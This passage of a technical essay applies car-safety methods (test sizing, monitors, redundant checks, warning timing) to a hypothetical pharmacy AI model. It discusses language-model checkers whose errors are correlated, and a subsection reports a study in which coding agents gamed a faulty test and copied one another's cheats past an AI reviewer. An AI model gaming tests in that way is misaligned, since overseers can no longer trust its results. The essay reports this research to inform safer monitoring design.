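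Language models have the same problem when developers ask them a question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose the pharmacy assistant judges each message five times and misses 5 per cent of emergencies on each try. If the misses were independent, the majority would be wrong for only 0.12 per cent of emergencies. But if 1 patient in 100 describes symptoms in words that the model always misreads, the majority is wrong for at least 1 per cent, even if the average for a single try is still 5 per cent. Repetition removes errors caused by random sampling and leaves the ones the model makes every time. (A second model helps only where it does not share those errors.)

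The developer should therefore report both the average miss rate and the share of test cases that the assistant misses on every try. Someone can then read the messages in the cases it always misses and look for a cause.

### The rule of three

A test without any failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, use a standard formula for what such a test does prove. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

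n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If n independent trials produce no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. To show that the refill assistant misses fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000, the developer needs to test it on 3,000 emergencies without a miss. Pai's target of 0.0002 would require 15,000 complete approaches without a failed alert.

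The number of emergencies needed depends on how much confidence the developer wants. For 99 per cent confidence the rule becomes 4.6/n, and for 50 per cent it becomes 0.7/n. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50 per cent for components. At that level, 700 emergencies would be enough. That would be a poor standard for the assistant, since a model exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

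BMW's engineers use a different estimate, (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). For 3,000 trials without a failure, it gives about 1 in 3,000, whereas the rule of three gives 1 in 1,000. BMW's figure is an average over all the failure rates that could have produced the result. This is useful for adding up risks, but the true rate could easily be higher, so a developer who needs an upper limit should use the rule of three.

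Good models can also fail the test. An assistant that misses 1 emergency in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of handling 3,000 without a miss. One that misses 1 in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance. The developer can make the test fairer by planning a larger one that allows one miss. With 4,750 emergencies and at most one miss, the test gives the same confidence, and the second assistant passes 92 per cent of the time. The developer has to choose this plan beforehand, because extending a test only after seeing a miss makes it easier for a bad model to pass.

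At 100 emergencies a month, collecting 3,000 from real traffic would take 30 months. A pharmacy chain with ten times as many patients would collect emergencies ten times as fast, but if it also tightened its limit to 1 in 10,000 to keep the harm constant, it would need 30,000 emergencies, which would still take 30 months.

The emergencies the assistant misses in real traffic are also unlabeled, so somebody would have to find them among six million conversations. And the developer would probably update the model several times in 30 months, while conversations with an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

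### Faster tests with constructed cases

Pharmacists could write 3,000 emergency messages in a few weeks. The arithmetic would be the same, but the result would apply only to messages like theirs. A pharmacist might write "I have chest pain and my left arm is numb" where a real patient might ask whether the new tablets could be causing indigestion. Rewording fifty stories sixty times each would also produce 3,000 messages, but they would contain much less information than 3,000 separate stories.

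BMW faced the same difficulty with the partly blocked lane. Its engineers estimate that proving the limit of 5 in 10 million directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, too many for public roads or a test track. They describe a way to combine road data with track tests. They fit a statistical model to data from cars already on the road, covering how the situation varies, including how far the stopped vehicle intrudes into the lane, its angle and the speed of the approaching car. They then draw 1,000 versions of the situation from the model and re-enact them on a test track, so that the artificial cases occur in realistic proportions.

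The pharmacy could do the same using records of past emergencies from its phone lines and chat service. It would measure how often patients name the symptom directly, write in a second language or mention it only in passing, then have pharmacists write test cases in the same proportions. The test would still leave out anything missing from the records.

System design can also reduce the amount of testing needed. BMW's example car brakes if at least two of its camera, radar and lidar detect the obstacle. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. If their failures are independent, the estimated probability that the car does not brake is 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops. The estimated probability is still 22 times the limit for the blocked lane, so the engineers would need better sensors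 or more data.

Constructed cases are especially good for finding out what makes a system fail. BMW's engineers compare two methods of testing whether four factors affect how far away a sensor detects a stopped vehicle: the vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the approaching car's speed, and rain. The first method changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their low setting. After 100 trials, it showed no effect of the angle. The second method uses all 16 combinations of high and low settings, and it showed the effect in 96 trials. The engineers generated the results from a known formula, so they could check which answer was right. In that formula, the angle matters only when the car is fast, and the first method changed the angle only at low speed.

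A language model may well have weaknesses of this kind. The assistant might recognise an indirect description of chest pain in fluent English, and a direct one in broken English, but miss an indirect description in broken English. Testers who changed only one feature at a time would never see that combination. A test that covers every combination equally often would include it, but would not measure the miss rate among real patients, so the developer needs a separate test with realistic proportions.

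### Known and unknown situations

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Patel and colleagues list the four resulting areas, shown here with examples from the hypothetical pharmacy assistant.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a refill request with the current brand name, which the assistant handled correctly in tests | Area 4: an unusual spelling that nobody tested but the assistant understands |
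| Hazardous | Area 2: a question with a discontinued brand name, which led to a wrong dose in tests | Area 3: a slang word for a symptom that nobody tested and the assistant misreads |

The work is meant to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. In Area 2, the developer knows what is wrong and can correct the model, add a check, or exclude the situation from the permitted use. If the system then passes a new test, the situation moves to Area 1.

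Area 3 is harder because nobody can list what is in it. The developer has to search, for example by trying unusual combinations of features, bringing in testers from outside the team and reviewing samples of real conversations. Each discovery moves a situation from Area 3 to Area 2, which lengthens the list of known hazards without making the product more dangerous. Judging the team by the length of that list would discourage it from searching.

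The grid also shows why the source of the test cases matters. Pharmacists write about emergencies they can imagine, so a perfect score on their cases mainly confirms that Area 2 is small. A random sample of real emergencies also includes situations nobody thought of, in proportion to how often they occur. If the assistant handles 3,000 of these without a miss, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the combined size of the two hazardous areas, including the hazards nobody anticipated. The assistant could still fail every time in some rare situation.

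### Test mileage for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have given engineers the most experience with this problem. When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Crashes were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

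That was the minimum, because it assumed no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. BMW's engineers call the attempt to demonstrate safety this way the "approval trap".

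The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

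The last row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. These differences are too large to be chance, but the comparison required many choices. For example, Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because people do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The figures exclude motorways and come from cities with little snow. The figures also combine every version of the software Waymo has used without a driver, so they do not measure the current version alone.

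An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports on crashes from 2021 to 2024, counting only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The reduction ranged from 35 per cent in San Francisco to 76 per cent in Phoenix, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4 per cent higher.

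The study *Rise of the machines* finds that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Its conclusions apply only to the vehicles studied. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

Waymo has driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, which are rare. For other evidence, it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in them. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

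Most of this evidence also came after the cars had begun carrying passengers. Less serious crashes gave useful results much earlier than serious ones. Similarly, the pharmacy could count both complete misses and emergencies that the assistant recognised only after the patient's second or third message. Late recognitions would be more common than complete misses, so a rise after an update would show up sooner.

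## Build checks that notice when the model is wrong

Testing lets the pharmacy's developer estimate how often the assistant misses an emergency, but it can't show which of today's conversations contains a miss. To find those misses, the product needs a *monitor*, a separate check that watches a component while it runs and signals when the component seems to be wrong. Cars have many monitors, and most of them work because broken parts behave oddly, but a model usually behaves the same way whether its answer is right or wrong.

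### How a car detects its own faults

A *range check* rejects a reading that a working sensor could not produce, such as a voltage above the top of its scale. A *rationality check* rejects a reading that makes no physical sense, such as a road speed that jumps from 20 to 90 kilometres an hour in a hundredth of a second. A *watchdog* is a timer that the software must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the control unit. The car can also measure the same quantity with two sensors and compare the results.

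Every check misses some faults, so engineers estimate its *diagnostic coverage*, the share of a part's dangerous faults that it detects. According to *Safety Mechanisms in ISO 26262* (2026), coverage below 60 per cent counts as none, from 60 as low, from 90 as medium and from 99 as high. If a sensor fails dangerously once in ten million hours, a check with 90 per cent coverage leaves one undetected failure in 100 million hours, which just misses the ASIL D target. A check with 99 per cent coverage leaves one in a billion hours.

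Suppose the pharmacy assistant tells a patient to take 10 milligrams of a drug a day when the doctor prescribed 10 milligrams a week. The table shows this error alongside the ISO 26262 coverage ratings in *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip.

| Check | Coverage rating | What it can miss in a car | Why the wrong dose passes |
|---|---|---|---|
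| Range check | Low | A reading stuck at a normal value | 10 milligrams is a normal amount |
| Rationality check | Medium | A slow drift | Patients take many drugs daily |
| Watchdog | Low, or medium if it also rejects resets that come too early | A wrong result that arrives on time | The reply arrives on time |
| Comparison of two sensors | High | A fault that affects both sensors | Nothing else has measured the right dose |

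Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, call this error a silent failure, meaning a confident wrong output with no crash or error code. Older checks, such as range checks and monitoring of a program's sequence of steps, are still worth having. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that they work the same way whether or not the software contains a trained model. They can catch a crashed model or an empty reply, but the developer needs another way to catch the wrong dose.

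### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

The easiest substitute is the model's own confidence. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 95 in 100 answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence are correct. The developer could then send every answer below some confidence threshold to a pharmacist.

Calibration only holds on average, though. If the assistant labels 1,000 messages as routine with 95 per cent confidence, about 50 labels will be wrong, and the confidence score won't identify them. The errors may also be concentrated in one group of people. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned components, gives the hypothetical example of a train's obstacle detector that is right 99.99 per cent of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users.

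Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how well confidence picks out errors. They had 15 open-weight language models judge whether claims were true, then looked for false claims that two models had both accepted. The confidence scores came from *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a wrongly accepted claim as more suspicious than a correctly accepted one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probe confidence scored 0.77, and a detector trained on labeled errors scored 0.82. On datasets new to the detectors, scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.66.

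That fall is a problem because developers most need a warning when the model gets a new kind of input. One response is to check the input itself and avoid using the model when the input looks too different from its training data. A train could reject very dark or blurry camera images. The pharmacy could do the same with a message in a language its testers never tried, or one that names a drug missing from the database.

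An unfamiliar-input detector works poorly for emergencies because it measures how unusual a message is, which is only loosely connected to whether the answer is wrong. Many strange messages are harmless, while a patient who mentions a tight chest when asking for an early refill uses ordinary words, so the message may look entirely familiar.

### Repeated answers and contradictions

The developer can also ask the model the same question several times. If five runs produce two different doses, at least one dose is wrong and a pharmacist should check them. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the dose is right, because repetition does not expose errors the model makes every time.

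Gorbett and colleagues used a stricter test, pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and software can detect this without having the correct answer. Up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11 per cent were.

The remaining errors were consistent. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" when the reverse is true hasn't contradicted itself. The pharmacy could ask its model whether a message might describe an emergency and, separately, whether it is safe to treat as routine. Two yes answers would reveal a problem. But a model that misclassified a heart attack as indigestion would pass this check by answering no to the first question and yes to the second.

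### Fixed rules

A simple rule can sometimes limit the harm without judging whether the model is right. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the paper on BMW's traffic-jam car, gives the example of a lane-keeping system with a cap on its steering force. The cap needs no complex software to interpret the road, and it lets the driver overpower the steering if the system misreads a lane marking. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train where a camera model controls the doors, and pressure sensors stop them from closing on a passenger the model missed.

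Yang and Wang built a monitor from a more elaborate rule and tested it on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Once the detector had classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it had to keep recognising the object with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames while the object stayed in that area. They wrote the rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and software turned it into a monitor that used less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's computing time.

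The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these, or 93.5 per cent. In one of those 29, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output for 12 frames. The monitor raised no alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, so its actual rate of false alarms in such conditions is probably below 3.6 per cent.

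The 93.5 per cent would count as medium coverage for a car part, but with only 31 failures the true figure could be as low as 79 per cent. Yang and Wang also used the monitor's own rule to define a failure, so their result shows how well the monitor enforces that rule. They did not measure what share of all dangerous perception errors the rule covers.

In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labeled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labeled a statue. On the road, however, the monitor could apply this rule only if another source, such as a thermal camera, showed that the supposed statue was a person.

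Fixed rules work well for the pharmacy's refills because software can compare each one with the live prescription record. They catch emergencies less reliably. A rule could send every message containing "chest", "faint" or "breathe" to a pharmacist, but it would miss an emergency that the patient describes as indigestion from the new tablets.

### Two checks that miss the same emergency

For messages like that one, the developer might add a second language model as a judge, but must first decide how to combine the two verdicts. BMW's example car brakes when two of its three sensors detect an obstacle. If one detection were enough, a single false detection would brake the car, and if all three had to agree, a single miss would prevent braking. To avoid missing an emergency, the pharmacy would probably accept more false alarms and let either model call for a pharmacist, so that the patient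 is in danger only if both models miss the emergency.

Suppose the assistant misses 2 per cent of emergencies and the checker misses 5 per cent. If their misses are independent, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent of emergencies, get past both, which just meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. But if the checker misses half of the emergencies that the assistant misses, 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 per cent, get past both, which is ten times the limit.

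Testing each model separately would not distinguish these cases, because the checker misses 5 per cent of all emergencies in both. But its diagnostic coverage of the assistant's misses drops from 95 to 50 per cent, a level that would count as no coverage in a car.

Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula. If the two models have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

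P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When ρ = 0, the two models' misses are independent and only the first term remains. For the pharmacy's models, a correlation of about 0.3 raises the joint miss rate to 1 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' text answers and 0.28 between probes, so the bad case is quite realistic. But their models made far more errors than the pharmacy's, on claims unrelated to emergencies, so the developer would still have to measure the correlation for this task.

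Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the pharmacy example, that difference would lower the joint miss rate from 1.2 to 0.9 per cent. Across the study's model pairs, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly.

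### Evidence that errors are shared

Engineers learned about this problem from ordinary software. In the 1980s, some hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams each write a version and combining the outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in a 1984 experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. (Leveson later developed STPA.) Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and all 27 then ran on the same million random cases.

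Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents, using the original specification.

| | Students | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases where two or more should fail, if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Cases where two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

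Two of the students' programs missed one case in which three points lie on a straight line, and four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' mathematical knowledge, not to the specification. Many of the AI agents drew the wrong circle around three points. Changing the agent, the underlying model or the programming language did not remove the overlap in their mistakes.

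Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three AI-written programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single-program failures came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two members of a group could outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times because their members shared a mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result for 224 programming problems. Groups of three achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all the versions.

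Judgements about text overlap in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences in each pair were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

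When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for independent judges of the same quality. The panel did no better than its best member. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and people often disagreed about the sentences. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

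Newer and larger panels have the same weakness, even on questions with definite answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

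Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. A stronger checker will miss fewer emergencies, but a larger share of its misses may be ones the assistant also misses.

### Agents that copy one another

Models can also start out behaving differently and become more alike by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

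Agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

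The most useful result for designers of monitors comes from an AI reviewer that read submitted code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, which would be high coverage in a car. The rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, 59 cheated themselves, although nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected".

The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Warnings from honest agents cut cheating in the networks from 30 to 12 per cent after three rounds. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so a misread symptom may not spread in the same way. Still, the pharmacy could easily remove rejected answers from anything its models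 read later. The checker should also judge the patient's message before it sees the assistant's reply, so that a confident "this is routine" cannot influence it.

### How to make checks more independent

The best way to make two checks fail differently is to give them different information. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends combining different kinds of sensor, such as radar and a thermal camera, because fog or glare is less likely to make both fail. Two language models that read the same ambiguous sentence are more likely to fail together, like two cameras facing a low sun.

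Before an early refill, the pharmacy's product could ask the patient about new symptoms, with buttons for yes and no. The answer wouldn't depend on a model's interpretation of the original message, though some patients will tap "no" out of habit. Software could also check the prescription record for a recently started drug that can have dangerous side effects. If it finds one, the request could go to a pharmacist even if both models classified it as routine.

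The developer then has to test the checks together, on emergencies that the assistant misses. At a miss rate of 2 per cent, 5,000 test emergencies would produce about 100 misses. If the checker catches about 95 of them, its errors are close to independent of the assistant's. If it catches only 50, the result matches the bad case from the earlier calculation, and the developer can read the other 50 messages to see what they have in common.

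With three or more checks, comparing them in pairs doesn't show how often they all fail together. Chen proves that two groups of models can have the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations, yet differ in how often every model fails at once. In the mathematics test, a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3 per cent of problems, less than half the actual figure. The pharmacy's developer should therefore count the emergencies that get past every check and compare that number with the limit.

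## Decide when to warn and in how many stages

A check that detects an emergency does no good if its warning comes too late or if people have learned to ignore it. Car makers have studied this problem mainly through forward collision warnings, which alert drivers when they are about to hit something ahead. A late warning leaves too little time to brake, but an earlier one is more likely to be unnecessary.

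### How early a car has to warn

A driver needs the warning while there is still room to stop. The car keeps its speed while the driver reacts and slows only once the brakes are on, so the distance it needs is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the braking rate. At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 37.5 metres before it starts to slow and another 52 while braking. It therefore has to warn about 90 metres before a stationary obstacle, which is 3.6 seconds away at that speed. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving steadily at 15 metres per second, v becomes the difference between the two speeds, and 23 metres is enough.

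Many drivers react more slowly or brake more gently than this. *Crash Warning System Interfaces* (Campbell, Richard and colleagues, 2007), a set of guidelines for NHTSA, cites tests in which 95 per cent of distracted drivers reacted to a surprise within 1.52 seconds. But test drivers who had to brake hard from 60 miles an hour at the last second for a stopped vehicle averaged a deceleration of only about 4.4 m/s². NHTSA's later guidance, *Human Factors Design Guidance for Driver-Vehicle Interfaces* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2016), puts reaction times in real traffic at 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, and sometimes longer. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and the gentler braking, the car in the example has to warn the driver 133 metres away instead of 90.

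The extra distance makes unnecessary warnings more likely because sensors are less accurate at long range and the situation has more time to change (Jones, 2007, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, MIT thesis). On a bend, for example, a car may point at a parked vehicle for a fraction of a second even though the driver is already turning away from it.

Jones describes each possible warning distance by the probability that the driver avoids the hazard after the warning and the probability that the driver would have avoided it anyway. Warning earlier raises both. The best distance depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than an unnecessary warning. Even if a crash is vastly worse, the car should not warn as early as possible, because unnecessary warnings make drivers distrust the system, and drivers who distrust it use up the extra time checking the road before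 they brake.

Early warnings can also change how people drive. In a simulator study described in the 2016 guidance, some drivers got a warning 3.2 seconds before a collision and others 2.2 seconds before. By the third day, the early group typically stayed 4.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.5 seconds for the late group. Drivers who increased their distance also set off far fewer warnings, so a one-day test may overstate how annoying an early warning will be.

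Better prediction can also make warnings earlier. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) reports that a trained model warned 2.8 seconds ahead on average, compared with 2.1 seconds for a rule based on distance and speed. The model gave at least 1.8 seconds' warning in 95 per cent of dangerous situations, which the paper describes as enough because an average driver reacts in 1.5 seconds. But a 1.8-second warning leaves only 0.3 seconds after the driver reacts. By the stopping formula, that is enough to avoid a crash only if the car is closing on the obstacle at 3.6 metres per second (about 13 kilometres an hour) or less.

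### False alarms and nuisance alarms

A *false alarm* is a warning when no threat exists, for example when a car's software mistakes a guardrail for a vehicle in its path. A *nuisance alarm* is a warning of a real potential threat that the driver considers unnecessary, perhaps because they have already seen the vehicle ahead and are about to brake. Drivers do not always distinguish the two.

For imminent crash warnings, which demand immediate action, Campbell and colleagues' 2016 guidance recommends at most 0.5 nuisance alarms per 100 miles, or about one a week for an average driver. In a field test with 0.83 per 100 miles, more than half the drivers found the rate acceptable, but some thought it too high and ignored warnings.

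A car can meet this limit even if most of its warnings are unnecessary. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year could get 50 nuisance alarms, while Campbell and colleagues' 2007 guidelines cite an estimate of about 15 genuine imminent warnings a year. Fewer than one warning in four would then be genuine. The share was similar in a General Motors field test, where 27 per cent of imminent alerts were genuine. Drivers in that test noticed that they often did not need to brake, and they stopped braking by reflex when an alert came.

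People tolerate far more alarms if they are unobtrusive. In one study of lane-change warnings, drivers did not mind 42 false alarms an hour. The warnings were small lights, and most came on when the driver was not looking at them or was unlikely to change lanes.

Designers can remove some alarms without improving the sensor. They can require it to detect the threat continuously for a minimum time before warning the driver, or suppress the warning once the driver starts to brake or steer away. The pharmacy assistant could similarly skip its warning if the patient has already written that an ambulance is coming.

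A false alarm rate also means little without its unit. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested an alarm that predicts when a driver is about to take over from a driver assistance system. At one setting, the false alarm rate was 5.3 per cent for short intervals but 10.0 per cent for the longer windows that contained them. The alarm caught 57 per cent of takeovers at that setting. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 2.3 per cent of windows but caught only 33 per cent of takeovers. Neither the interval rate nor the window rate shows how many false alarms a driver would get in an hour.

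The pharmacy's developer could make the same mistake by testing single messages. If a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag almost 10 per cent of ten-message conversations.

### One stage or several

A one-stage system gives only the imminent warning. A two-stage system first gives a cautionary warning, which asks for attention and possibly action. A graded system adds further steps or shows the danger continuously. The 2016 guidance gives reasons for each:

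| Design | When to consider it |
|---|---|
| One stage | Drivers would see the early warning as a nuisance, false alarms would cost too much trust, or the danger develops too fast for a cautionary warning to help |
| Two stages | The aim is to change habits such as following too closely, hard braking could itself cause harm (as on a bus), or the hazard is in the next lane |
| Graded | The driver needs continuous information, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead |

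Most of the research behind the guidance recommends two stages, but one stage sometimes works better. In tests with distracted drivers, a single warning was more effective than two stages when the cautionary stage was only visual. A likely reason is that a driver looking at a phone does not see a light on the dashboard. The cautionary stage can also be so short that drivers are confused when it turns into an imminent warning.

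Jones's results support warning drivers in two stages. Drivers in a simulator faced events that would end in a collision unless they responded, such as an oncoming car turning across their path. Drivers given both an early and a late warning, with a display showing where the hazard was, avoided more hazards than those without the early warning. They also tended to react earlier and more consistently.

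With two-stage warnings, a driver who is still dealing with the early message may respond late to the urgent one. *Driver-Vehicle Interfaces for Advanced Crash Warning Systems* (Lerner, Singer and colleagues, 2015) describes two simulator experiments that tested this, one with distracted drivers. The early message did not necessarily slow the response to the urgent one, and drivers tended to react faster when the gap between the two was longer. There was some evidence that drivers responded worse when both messages used the same sense. For example, they responded more slowly to a warning tone after an earlier tone, but faster after a spoken message.

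Newer work has not settled the timing of staged warnings. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) studies a scent followed by a sound as a way to prompt drivers to take back control. It describes recent research in which an early stage prepares the driver and a later one calls for action, but it does not report a best interval between them.

### From sight to sound

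The 2016 guidance advises designers to change the type of signal as danger grows, starting with a light or symbol and adding sound when the driver must act. It recommends against sound and vibration for cautionary warnings about hazards ahead, because these warnings are frequent and would soon annoy drivers.

The sound also has to be recognisably urgent. Lewis, Eisert and colleagues (2017), in *Urgency Coding Validations*, identify five features that make it so:

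- a base frequency from 1,000 to 2,500 hertz
- at least three harmonics, which make the sound harsher
- bursts of 200 milliseconds or less
- very short gaps between bursts, of 15 to 125 milliseconds
- full intensity for at least 70 per cent of the signal

On a real road at 60 miles an hour, between 84 and 98 per cent of drivers recognised sounds with the main features as alarms. Drivers recognised seat vibrations as alarms much less often. They nearly always felt the vibrations, but the most common interpretation of all nine was a social notification, such as a text message.

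Even a good warning sound may not prevent a collision, because the driver still has to brake. When Lewis and colleagues staged a surprise hazard in a simulator, the sound with all five features did not significantly reduce the number of collisions the first time drivers heard it, but those who crashed were traveling at an average of 31 miles an hour, compared with 45 for drivers who had no warning.

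### Warning compared with automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking can brake a car without waiting for the driver, and studies of police-reported crashes suggest that this prevents many more crashes than a warning alone. Automotive Fleet's *Automatic Braking Cutting Rear-End Crashes* (2016) reports an early comparison by IIHS, and Autoblog (2022) reports a larger one by PARTS, a research partnership between NHTSA and car makers. The most recent PARTS figures for injuries are in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025).

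| Study | Rear-end crashes, warning alone | Rear-end crashes, warning and braking | Rear-end crashes with injuries, warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2016 | −23% | −39% | −42% |
| PARTS, 2022 | −16% | −49% | −53% |
| PARTS, 2025 | Not studied | −49% | −55% (moderate or worse injuries) |

The 2025 study did not assess warning-only systems because too few newer cars have a warning without braking, so the 2022 study remains the better comparison. Both PARTS studies are limited in an important way because the researchers knew which features a car had when it left the factory but not whether the driver had switched them off.

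The stopping formula helps explain the difference. Automatic braking removes most of the reaction time, so the car in the earlier example can start braking 52 metres from the obstacle instead of warning the driver at 90. That leaves another 37.5 metres to confirm that the danger is real, which matters because braking hard for no reason can cause a crash, whereas an unnecessary dashboard light rarely does.

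Results for other features are mixed. In the 2025 PARTS study, lane-departure warning alone did not significantly reduce crashes in which a car ran off the road. Warning plus automatic steering reduced these crashes by 5.3 per cent, and those in which someone had a moderate or worse injury by 9.2 per cent. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5 per cent, so automatic action does not guarantee a large benefit.

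Some warnings work without automatic action. UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan's transport research institute, found that General Motors' lane change alert reduced lane-change crashes by 13 per cent. A driver who sees the alert in time only has to stay in the lane, which is easier than an emergency stop.

The pharmacy assistant has a limited equivalent of automatic braking. It can hold a refill and withhold its routine reply without waiting for anyone to react, which stops it from falsely reassuring the patient. But it cannot treat a heart attack, so a person still has to respond to the warning.

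### Why most emergency alarms would be false

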